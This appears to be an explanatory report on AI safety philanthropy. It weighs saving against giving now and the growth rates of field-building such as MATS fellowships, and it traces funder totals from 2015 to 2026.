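MacAskill expects money to remain very useful. In Forethought's July episode, he and Davidson start from the tenfold to hundredfold returns described earlier. A commenter on Manifund's reply to the episode doubted that anyone can know such returns in advance. If they were easy to foresee, the commenter wrote, people in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. The commenter still owns as many AI shares as possible. This seems reasonable, since someone can bet on high returns without planning a charity's budget around them.

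MacAskill expects a period after AGI arrives when AI systems can do much of the world's research and donors can direct them, which is a reason not to treat AGI as a deadline for spending. Donors would not have to wait to hire people, so they could quickly put AI researchers to work on pandemic defences, information security and methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems. He also mentions neglected "armchair" fields such as population ethics, which studies how to value futures with different numbers of people. AI labour might speed these fields up the most because they need no laboratory.

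The case for saving depends on whether donors will be able to buy AI research labour during the intelligence explosion. The company with the best AI may keep it for its own research, and if it does sell access, donors will have to match what other customers would pay. If an hour of AI research earns a drug company $1,000, a charity will probably pay about that much, even if the hour costs $5 to run. Cook and Corlouer had a similar worry. They guessed that only a few experts inside the leading company would be able to contribute at the end.

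MacAskill also expects "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while, because prices will shift quickly when thinking becomes cheap and large institutions will be slow to respond. He thinks, for example, that the patent system would stop making sense, presumably because patents exist to reward slow, expensive research. Superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice might also be available only to a small elite, and donors might pay to spread it more widely. Profit-seeking investors won't compete for these bargains, but other donors will. Many of the new donors work at AI companies and may adapt to AI faster than anyone else.

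He raises several objections himself. New money may crowd out old, heavy spending may attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. Donors may also lose their commitment during a long period of saving. He suggests they could prevent this by irrevocably giving control to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. A donor who gives up control is safe from their own later selfishness, but also loses the power to correct a mistaken plan. He discussed handing off philanthropy again in October, in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an episode with the researcher Mia Taylor that also covers spending after superintelligence.

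His main worry is that AI labour can't speed up learning from the real world. Suppose a project needs three years of planning and analysis and one year of trials. Even if AI makes the planning and analysis instant, the project still takes a year. A donor who starts with six months of the intelligence explosion left gets nothing from the project, however much AI labour the money buys. Donors can avoid this by funding the trials beforehand, which means spending some of the money now.

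MacAskill has not published the case as an article, and Forethought's page of his work, *William MacAskill*, had no written version at the end of November 2026. The 5% figure comes from a draft that Forethought showed to Manifund and a few others, so the public can't check how he reached it.

### How far apart are 5% and 30–50%?

A donor with $10 billion who gives 5% before the end of 2029 would give $500 million, or about $150 million a year from August 2026. Giving Manifund's 30% to 50% over the same period would mean $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion a year. MacAskill thinks the opportunities available now are worth taking and perhaps amount to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One donor of this size could cover a good part of them by giving his 5%.

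A simple calculation shows what each side must believe. Suppose that the donor splits the money between the years up to 2029 and the years after, and that savings grow tenfold in between. The donor should keep saving until an extra dollar does equal good in either period. Let s be the money saved divided by the money given early. The split is then best if

w = s^η × 10^(η − 1)

where w is how much good an extra dollar does after 2029, compared with before, if donors give the same amount in both periods. It includes the chance that later money does nothing. The table gives the w that would justify each plan:

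| Share given by the end of 2029 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 3.9 | 19 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At η = 1, the investment return doesn't affect how much to save, so even hundredfold growth wouldn't support saving 95%. To save that much, the donor would have to think later money 19 times as useful, or about 3,600 times as useful at η = 2. High investment returns support MacAskill's figure only if the value of extra spending diminishes fairly slowly.

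At η = 0.7, Cook and Corlouer's guess for research, later money must be about four times as useful as today's to justify a spending rate of 5%, and somewhat less useful than today's to justify 30% to 50%. AI labour could easily make a later dollar four times as productive, but extinction, seizure or a large influx of money from other donors could just as easily make it less useful than a dollar today.

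Early grants can make later ones more useful. The calculation leaves out this important effect, which favours giving more than the table implies.

### Will other donors' money rise too?

Manifund thinks that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI. For example, suppose a donor's $1 billion would be half of everything given this year. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, it becomes $10 billion. But Manifund expects future donors to give AI shares worth about $100 billion a year at today's prices. If those shares also grow tenfold, annual giving reaches $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion is about 1% of it. If influence depends on a donor's share of all giving, waiting cuts it by a factor of fifty.

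Shared growth alone would only cancel the gain from investing. The donor loses ground because people who give nothing today start to give.

Judging a dollar by its share of total giving is the same as assuming η = 1 for all donors together. The next table compares the good done by a dollar saved with the good done by a dollar given now, for different amounts of new giving. It keeps Manifund's other numbers and assumes the work is as useful later as it is today.

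| New giving per year, at today's share prices | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| $10 billion | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| $40 billion | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| $100 billion | 0.4 | 0.02 |

When returns diminish more slowly, the loss is much smaller. At η = 0.5, saving is still better if new donors give less than about $18 billion a year. Even with $100 billion of new giving, AI labour would only have to make the work a bit more than twice as useful for saving to be better. At η = 1, AI labour would have to make the work about fifty times as useful.

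The $100 billion also looks high. The Anthropic co-founders' $112 billion of pledges is a total for all causes, not a yearly sum. TNW estimates the coming wave at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock market listings.

The assumption of shared growth is easier to defend. Chen suspects that much of the wealth of Tallinn, Moskovitz and AI company staff depends on AI. Manifund doubts that many donors both expect a singularity in 2029 and keep their money in cash.

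Crowding probably matters most in politics. Opponents of AI regulation include large technology companies and investors with AI shares, so their budgets for lobbying and campaigns will grow along with the donors' own. In such a contest, money does more good the larger its share of total spending, much as Manifund assumes. In safety research, by contrast, other donors' money uses up the best projects but doesn't cancel those projects' results.

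In Trammell's model of two funders, the impatient one pays for the early years because it knows the patient one will cover the later ones. Donors who can't yet sell their shares have to act as the patient funder. A donor with cash can rely on them for the later period and concentrate on the present, when little other money is available. This is a good reason to give now even for someone who agrees with MacAskill about where most of the money should eventually go.

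### Organisations, elections and human control

Manifund also argues that some things take calendar time. An organisation must work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of its staff and outsiders. Funders need practice too. MacAskill partly agrees. He distinguishes ordinary giving from giving that prepares donors to spend well at the crucial time, and thinks the second kind will often be the best use of money, better than investing. Manifund answers that the two kinds are quite similar, since an ordinary grant also builds up an organisation. If that is right, more of today's grants are the kind MacAskill favours, and 5% looks too low by his own standards.

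There is some evidence that good projects are going unfunded. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applicants when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and by 2025 many were growing beyond what the fund could support. This suggests that a few more grants would do nearly as much good as the ones already made, but it doesn't show that the field could make good use of another billion dollars a year.

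Donors who wait might have to scale up their giving very abruptly. The donor with $10 billion who gives 5% early would have $95 billion left after tenfold growth. To spend it all during a one-year intelligence explosion, the donor would have to increase annual giving from $150 million to $95 billion, more than 600 times as much. AI staff could help, and according to Manifund, MacAskill suggests that a donor might "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Manifund replies that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

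That objection is strongest for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because a donor would need a trustworthy AI before paying it to find out how to make AI trustworthy. The objection is weaker for products that people can test without trusting whoever designed them, such as a vaccine or a repair to insecure software.

Some work is slow for physical reasons. A reader of Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. The reader thought this work should happen well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise as AGI gets close.

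Elections also have fixed dates, and a donor who was saving has already missed the 2026 American elections. Manifund expected $20 billion of spending on those elections and probably much more in 2028, and thinks that having wise leaders in charge during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. An extra $100 million would have added only half a percent to the 2026 total, so the case for donating to elections depends on money aimed at AI in particular. That spending was much smaller in 2025, when safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence American policy and major figures in the AI industry announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. Early money may also have more influence because few voters choose a candidate based on AI yet. If AI becomes as prominent as inflation or immigration, politicians will have more reason to follow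 voters and less to listen to donors.

### Survival or a better future?

Zvi rejects MacAskill's plan outright. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion of Manifund's reply, he argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to make it go well. He says money will be far less useful later, because people will either be dead or have already lost, or be winning with plenty of funding and no important decisions left to influence. He accepts that donors can hedge across different futures. He also objects that if investing in AI has any effect, it speeds up the problem, though buying existing shares probably has little effect.

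Zvi's two cases leave out the intelligence explosion itself, which is when MacAskill wants to spend. If the explosion lasts several years and people keep control for most of that time, money spent then could matter a great deal. If the outcome is settled within weeks, or before the explosion begins, Zvi is right.

Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the forum, explained the dispute differently. She said MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so aiming for the best one is worth far more than preventing extinction.

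Suppose extinction scores 0, the best possible future scores 100, and the chance of survival is 80%. If a typical surviving future scores 10, making survival certain would add 2 points to the expected score, while raising every surviving future to 100 without changing the chance of survival would add 72. If a typical surviving future scores 90, making survival certain would add 18 points, and raising every surviving future to 100 would add 8.

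Donors should weigh the risk of extinction differently when deciding whether to save, depending on what they value most. For someone who cares mostly about the quality of the future, a 20% risk of extinction reduces the expected value of their savings by about a fifth, which is little compared with a tenfold return. For someone who cares mostly about survival, money still unspent when the danger has passed is worth almost nothing.

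A low score for typical futures shows that donors should care about more than survival, but not that they should wait. The case for waiting also depends on the quality of the future still being undecided during the intelligence explosion, and on donors knowing better by then how to improve it. Carol N says only that how to improve it might be clearer by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think that some of the most important decisions will come early.

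### Should holders of AI shares sell now?

In 2025, before MacAskill made his case, a group of AI safety advocates argued for nearly the opposite. They urged people who planned to donate some of their shares in leading AI companies to sell and donate most of that portion immediately. They expected so much new money within one or two years that good projects would become harder to find than funding. Anthropic's listing in autumn 2026 fits that prediction, though one reader had doubted it because existing funders could already spend ten times as much and were not doing so.

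They also advised donors who were unsure about timing to swap private shares for public ones, such as Nvidia or Google. Those donors would still gain if AI did well and could sell whenever a good grant came up. This advice holds even for donors who accept MacAskill's argument, since waiting for the right moment is only useful if they can sell when it comes.

The strongest reply was that donors will be wiser in a year. The person who made it had recently put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, and regretted it after concluding that such funds can't pay for the best opportunities. These include much political work, because the funds can give only to tax-deductible charities, which may do only limited lobbying.

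Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose you value a dollar for your favourite project now as much as $1.70 for it in a year. Because you may change your mind about the project, $1.40 that you can spend on anything might be worth as much as $1.70 tied to it. Waiting then makes sense if you expect a return above 40%, rather than 70%. On these numbers, ordinary returns are still too low to justify waiting. But a third commenter calculated that a mix of Google, Nvidia and TSMC shares, bought partly with borrowed money, had returned about 64% a year. A donor who expected that to continue should wait.

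One person expected to be wiser later but didn't think that this outweighed the case for giving now. Others answered that most of the learning will come from work done in the meantime, which someone has to fund. One suggested listing the questions whose answers would change your strategy and paying for work on those. That is good advice for a donor who doesn't know what to fund, but it works only for questions that research can settle before the money is needed.

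### Why small donors might be different

Diminishing returns can't fully explain why MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A small donor's $10,000 could also grow tenfold, and if small and large donors choose from the same projects, an extra dollar does the same good whoever gives it.

The exemption makes more sense if small donors can pay for things that large donors can't. American law limits how much one person may give to a candidate, so many small donors together can give more than one rich donor can. The advocates who urged shareholders to sell also recommended organisations that took no money from Moskovitz or limited how much they accepted from him. A small gift can be worth more to such a group than an equal gift from its largest possible funder.

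A couple in Boston who had given away half of their income since 2014 drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025, with a preference for political donations. They believed that they were in a critical window for influencing AI, and that money given now would help organisations use the larger sums they expected soon. Their income was smaller by then, because one of them had left a large technology company for a nonprofit that is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. Their net worth still rose 18% that year after inflation, because their retirement savings were in shares.

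The couple were choosing between giving and saving for their own retirement, rather than between giving now and giving more later. They thought personal savings would improve their lives only if the future turned out fairly normal, and that this was becoming less likely as AI advanced. Savings wouldn't help them if things went very badly, and they wouldn't need the money if things went very well. A charitable fund faces the same problem unless there is a period before either extreme when AI can do most of the work and people still decide what it does.

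## Does early spending on people and organisations grow faster than invested money?

Field-building is spending that enlarges the pool of people and organisations able to do AI safety work, such as training, fellowships and start-up grants. Its effects can grow over time, as invested money can. A researcher whose training a funder pays for this year may be supervising others in three years, or running an organisation that employs twenty people. Advocates of early giving claim that this growth outpaces investment returns, so a dollar spent on field-building now yields more useful work at the critical time than a dollar invested now and spent then.

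### When early spending wins

The effect of a training grant grows when the people it trains bring in others who would not have joined without them. It shrinks when people leave or their skills go out of date. Write g for the yearly growth that the grant causes and a for the yearly loss. The invested dollar grows at the real return, r, and it also gains if the same work gets cheaper by a share k each year. For small rates, early spending wins if

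g − a > r + k

Only growth that the grant causes belongs in g. If the field grows 25% a year because governments and companies are hiring, that growth doesn't count.

The price of training a researcher affects the choice between spending now and investing to spend later only if the price changes over time. If it stays the same, a high price makes both options worse in the same proportion, so the price doesn't appear in the condition.

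Every input in this example is an assumption. A $1 million grant adds ten researchers. Each year the group brings in new people equal to 20% of its size, while 10% of its members leave or fall behind, so it grows by 10% a year and reaches about 16 after five years. The alternative is to invest the $1 million for five years and then train researchers at the same $100,000 each.

| Real return | Money after five years | Researchers it then adds | Later price at which the two options tie |
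|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.3 million | 13 | $79,000 |
| 20% | $2.5 million | 25 | $155,000 |
| 60% | $10.5 million | 105 | $651,000 |

Here field-building grows faster than an ordinary share portfolio but slower than fast-growing AI shares. For it to outgrow AI shares, training people would have to get 9% more expensive every year if the shares return 20% a year, and 45% more expensive if they return 60%. A 60% annual return multiplies money about tenfold in five years, which is the low end of what MacAskill and Davidson expect. If AI shares rose that much, researchers would probably cost more too, because AI companies compete for the same people.

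The example leaves out the research that the early group does over the five years. This adds up to about 61 person-years, while the invested money produces no research. But at $150,000 a year, the salaries come to about $9 million, nine times the original grant, and the other donors who pay them could have invested that money instead. Early training is therefore worthwhile only if the research done before the critical time is worth the salaries, or if the group's growth alone beats the market.

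Training also takes time. If funders know when the critical period will come, this affects spending early and saving equally, because training must start equally far in advance either way. If the date is unknown, the delay hurts the saver more. For example, if training takes two years and the saver gets only one year's warning, nobody trained with the savings will be ready in time.

### How fast has the field grown?

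In September 2025 one researcher estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The researcher's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. These figures imply that the total grew 40% a year, though part of the rise may come from a more thorough search. Curves fitted to the 2025 data show slower growth since 2010, at 21% a year for technical staff and 24% for technical organisations. The number of non-technical staff grew roughly linearly, then faster from about 2023.

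The researcher found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed staff numbers from their websites. The dataset uses each organisation's 2025 staff number for every year since its founding, so one that grew from three people to thirty appears to have always had thirty. The 21% growth estimate is therefore probably too low. The list also contains one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at one listed centre said it had 18 technical staff rather than 10. Someone at another thought only about a quarter of its 25 staff worked on the governance of transformative AI.

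The total also depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-written wiki, attributes to 80,000 Hours an estimate of several thousand people, including those in universities and AI companies.

None of these counts separates growth that donors caused from growth that would have happened anyway. The 2025 list gives some idea of the latter. It includes about 440 staff at organisations founded since 2023, about 135 of whom work for the British, American and EU governments. Donors did not create these government jobs, though some of the people in them may have come through programmes that donors paid for.

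### What do training programmes produce?

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for twelve weeks, publishes an unusual amount about its results. Its recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reports that MATS has had 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

Alumni surveys reach only some alumni. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported answers from 72 people, 46% of those who had attended the first four programmes. Of these 72, 78% were working on alignment, so the share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%, depending on what the others were doing. The analysis also lists two people who had joined the pretraining team at Anthropic, which builds more capable models, so a safety grant can end up adding staff to capabilities work.

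MATS (2026) analysed a later survey, but the results are harder to interpret. In the analysis's table, the share of respondents at AI safety organisations ranges from 83% to 100% across cohorts, while the text gives a range of 50% to over 80%. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

Even a completely accurate survey of alumni would not show how many would have entered the field without the programme. MATS made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, so employers might well have noticed the people it chose anyway. MATS also scored and ranked applicants, which makes it possible to identify those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out. Comparing these two groups would show much more about the programme's effect than asking graduates what it did for them.

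When MATS did ask, 32 respondents mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV or a reference helps one person win a job, but the field doesn't gain a researcher if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

These figures allow a rough estimate of g. MATS has had just over 100 mentors for its 446 fellows, or about one fellow per mentor per year. Suppose that one in ten alumni becomes a mentor, that 80% of the people they train stay in the field, and that half of those would not have joined otherwise. Each hundred alumni then add four people a year, so g is 4%. Half of all alumni would have to become mentors to reach the 20% in the worked example. With 4% growth and 10% losses a year, ten researchers shrink to about seven in five years, so early spending does worse than investing the money, even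 at a 5% return.

Counting the jobs that founders create raises the estimate somewhat. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and three of these, Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, had about 29 staff between them in the 2025 count. But some of those staff may themselves be MATS alumni, and 29 jobs is small compared with 446 fellows. Cook and Corlouer's second model uses an initial growth rate of 40% a year for a stock of money, people, skills and trust. The MATS figures don't support a rate that high for people alone.

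The cost of training is clearer, though most of the figures are minimums. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, and also pays for housing, meals, travel and a research manager. If 80% of fellows stay in the field, the stipend and computing alone cost $34,000 for each one who stays. *Field Building Analysis*, another machine-written wiki, gives $5,000 to $40,000 per career change, which looks low for intensive programmes. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's programme page, each fellow receives $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month of computing, or roughly $125,000 in all. If half of those who stay would have entered the field anyway, the cost per added researcher doubles. That matters when comparing training with other grants, but cancels out when comparing training now with training later.

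A survey of MATS alumni, sent out in summer 2025, suggests how long their work takes to appear. Of the respondents whose latest programme was that summer, 33–40% had published something since, compared with 70–75% of those from the previous winter. Each group had only 10 to 20 people. Finding mentors and choosing fellows for an extra cohort also takes months, so a grant probably takes a year or more to produce its first papers. Producing someone who can supervise others must take longer.

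### A model of money and people

The rough estimate uses a fixed growth rate. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) instead describes a social movement that chooses how fast it grows. The movement can invest its money or spend it on direct work or recruiting. Its members can do direct work, recruit, or take ordinary jobs and donate their earnings.

Two equations describe how the money and the membership change each year. The version below uses example values from an earlier draft, Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, and leaves out trends in wages and in the difficulty of recruiting:

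- change in money = 6% of money − spending on direct work − spending on recruiting + members' donated earnings
- change in members = b × (recruiting money^0.5 × recruiters^0.5)^0.44 − 5% of members

b measures how easy recruiting is. Doubling both the money and the number of people used for recruiting brings in 36% more members a year, and doubling only the money brings in 16% more. But losses rise in proportion to the membership.

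In the published model, a patient movement therefore stops growing. For example, if a field loses 10% of its people each year and recruits at most 200 a year, it will settle at 2,000 people, with 200 leaving and 200 joining each year. Sempere notes that this result depends on how steeply the returns to recruiting diminish. If money can always buy more recruits, the movement can grow indefinitely.

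Meanwhile the money keeps growing, so people become scarce relative to it. In 2020 Trammell argued that the balance between money and people would go up and down, so it made sense to earn and invest for a time when money was short again. After building the model, he changed his mind. He and Sempere thought it plausible that earning money to donate had become less valuable relative to doing the work, and would continue to do so. They were unsure whether effective altruism had reached the point where its members should stop earning to donate. The Anthropic fortunes make a shortage of money even less likely.

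Sempere's draft is more useful to a funder deciding how much to spend. The best amount to spend on recruiting does not depend on how rich the movement is, as long as the movement can afford that amount. Sempere suggests this is because a movement should keep recruiting until the return on doing so falls to the return on investments. If recruiting starts out returning 10% a year and investments return 6%, the movement spends until recruiting returns just over 6%. If investments returned 20%, the same movement would spend nothing on recruiting.

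This rule sets a sum of money rather than a share of wealth. If spending $150 million a year is enough to push the return on field-building down to the market return, a funder with $1 billion should spend 15% of its wealth on field-building each year, and one with $10 billion only 1.5%. MacAskill's 5% by the end of 2029 also works out to about 1.5% a year. The 5% could therefore be reasonable for a very rich donor but far too low for a smaller one, if few others are funding the field.

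The model fits AI safety only loosely. It has no arrival date for transformative AI, and it assumes that all members are equally able and that research never makes later work more efficient. An early draft simulated periods of 1,000 to 10,000 years. One reader pointed out that money also leaves movements when donors lose interest, which lowers the effective return on saving. Another warned in 2021 that FTX could easily lose 90% of its value. FTX collapsed the following year, but researchers who had trained with its money still had their skills.

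### Is the field already full?

Research fellowships in AI safety expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people counted in the whole field in 2025. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 people from nine fellowships, found that more than 10% went on to another fellowship. Nearly a third of the fellows at two of the programmes had done another one before or after. If trained people are waiting for jobs, a funder who saves can hire them later without paying for their training, and one who spends early does better to pay for jobs than for more training.

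One reader thought growth in technical staff numbers was already slowing in 2025. The researcher answered that the year wasn't over and the list was missing organisations still to come. That may be right, but new organisations don't help unless they have people able to run them.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations reject promising juniors because they have too few senior researchers to train them. The same shortage would limit a funder who saved, because a fund can grow tenfold in five years but extra money can't quickly produce experienced mentors. If the shortage of mentors is the main constraint, early money does most good when it helps people become mentors, and later money can then pay for the newcomers they train.

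MATS, which has an interest in believing that training can expand, thinks it can make better use of its mentors. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on MATS's interviews with 31 leading figures in the field, identifies a group it calls "amplifiers", who are strong managers and communicators. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting them was the easiest improvement. They need not be outstanding researchers, so the supply may be larger. MATS is also hiring more than 40 people to double its size, according to its *Recruiting Lead* listing, and is seeking someone to headhunt mentors for three or four intakes a year, according to its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* listing (2026).

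### Will fast money buy poor projects?

Only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. If their budgets doubled in a year, each would have to assess more applicants in the same time, and applicants who care mostly about the money would be more likely to get funded. Poor projects also take up the time of mentors and senior staff, so they can slow the field's growth as well as waste grant money.

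Training programmes are so selective that they could probably expand somewhat without accepting weaker candidates. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and even the best hiring tests predict performance only moderately well, so programmes must be turning away some people as good as those they take. Some admit fewer people than they have room for. Start-up grants are riskier because the organisations have no track record. A funder can limit its losses by starting with a small grant and paying more only if the first year goes well. This also teaches the funder things it would not learn by saving the money.

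### Will AI do the work first?

AI systems may soon do the work that today's trainees are learning to do. If AI halves the value of a researcher's skills every two years, the sixteen researchers in the worked example would do the work of fewer than three of today's researchers after five years. The same progress would make saved money more useful, so both effects would favour saving over early spending.

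So far, though, automation seems to be changing which people organisations want. According to the MATS interviews, it raised the standard for human researchers, and organisations wanted people who could work independently and direct others. Someone still has to decide what AI systems should investigate and whether to believe the results. Junior researchers can learn to do that, but only if they have enough time before AI takes over the junior work. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2032 can still train beginners, but one who expects it in 2028 would do better to recruit people with experience in other areas, such as research management, government or information security. Nearly half of the AI company vacancies in one analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills, and very few programmes help people with those skills move into AI safety.

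## How much have AI safety funders spent from 2015 to 2026?

For most of the past decade, a handful of donors gave tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving, then committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, about six times its 2024 total.

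### What the totals count

Published totals for one funder in one year can differ nearly fourfold. For 2024, when Coefficient Giving was still Open Philanthropy, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for technical safety research alone. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a tally of public grant databases, puts all of the funder's AI safety grants at $63.6 million. The funder's own total of $168 million also covers security and field-building, and it may include grants that never appeared in the public database.

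Money committed in one year may also be paid out over several. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is worth $68 million over three years. The whole sum counts towards 2026, but Epoch will have about $23 million a year to spend. If the average 2026 grant lasts two or three years, $1 billion of commitments will give the field roughly $330 million to $500 million a year.

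Adding up organizations' totals can count the same money twice. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, announced commitments of more than $30 million for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, and the money already appears in the funders' totals. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, equal to nearly half of what the LTFF gave out that year.

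Coefficient Giving also pays for global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. AI safety therefore accounts for about half. The table separates these categories. Longview Philanthropy, which appears there once, advises wealthy donors on where to give.

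| Funder | Year | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna and Moskovitz | about 2015 | $1 million | One gift to the Future of Life Institute | Forbes India |
| Good Ventures | 2017 | $30 million | One grant to OpenAI | Forbes India |
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $80 million | Spending on AI risk | Cook and Corlouer |
| FTX Future Fund | February to August 2022 | $32 million | AI safety grants, estimated | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
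| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $46 million | AI safety grants in its database | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| SFF | 2023 | $30 million | AI safety grants | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| LTFF | 2023 | $4.3 million | AI share of $6.7 million, estimated | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety grants in its database | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
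| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| SFF | 2024 | $13.2 million | AI share of $19.9 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| LTFF | 2024 | $4 million | AI share of $5.4 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments, same categories as 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
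| SFF | 2025 | $35 million | AI safety grants | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | over $60 million | Money it directed for its donors | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | Commitments, same categories as 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| SFF | 2026 | $20–40 million (planned) | AI safety grants | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
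| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | over $1 billion | All causes, with over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | $2 billion (expected) | All causes | Smith |

### The first grants

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dates the field's rapid growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015, mostly through training programmes and young research centres that were free to try different approaches. Its current chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held the work back at first. More money would not have solved either problem quickly.

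In 2017 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. That is equal to about 9% of the roughly $336 million that, by the overview's count, Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in the years after 2017. A commenter on a recent Coefficient Giving recruitment post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The couple have no stake in OpenAI, so they can't give away any of its later gains. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in a $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes India puts his stake at about $500 million in November 2025. If he bought shares only in that round, their value had grown at least fourfold. The couple have moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large gain goes to charity and nobody suspects a conflict of interest.

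Berger's favourite example of a successful early grant is much smaller. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The first intake had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and MATS now runs several intakes a year of around 100 fellows each. Berger chose this example after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the average early grant. But the OpenAI money would have paid for 120 grants of that size, and a funder needs only a few to succeed.

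Tallinn's SFF began in 2019 and gave about $53 million to AI safety in its first few years. The overview lists median grants of $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF, which often pays a single researcher's salary.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. At that pace it would have given $64 million in a year, four-fifths of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. That was a lot by the field's standards, but less than 0.4% of the $17 billion that Bankman-Fried supposedly owned.

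FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund shut down. Many grantees who had received money after 11 August had to return it. The fund could no longer pay grants it had promised, so people who had left jobs or hired staff because they expected that money had to find another funder.

FTX is mixed evidence for giving sooner. Recipients mostly kept the fund's early grants, while the fortune that was supposed to pay for decades of giving vanished within days. A donor worried about losing a fortune therefore has a reason to give sooner. But FTX had used its customers' money, so slower giving would have left more to return to them.

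### Lean years, 2023 and 2024

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. Both are below the $80 million for 2021, though the two sources may have counted different grants. SFF's AI safety giving fell from $30 million to $13.2 million. The overview puts all AI safety funding in 2024 at $111 million, which includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million that OpenAI gave to outside researchers. Using Open Philanthropy's own broader figure instead of the database count would bring the total to about $216 million.

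Good Ventures also withdrew from some smaller areas in 2024. This changed who received money more than how much the foundation spent, since Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose that year by either count. But organisations in those areas had few other funders to turn to. SFF and the LTFF together gave AI safety about $17 million in 2024, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's commitments.

### Coefficient Giving's scale-up, 2025 and 2026

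Growth began with technical research. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's technical team concluded that better AI models had made safety experiments easier to run, and that a shortage of money and people, rather than of good research ideas, now limited progress. The team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified how it approved grants. Its spending rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

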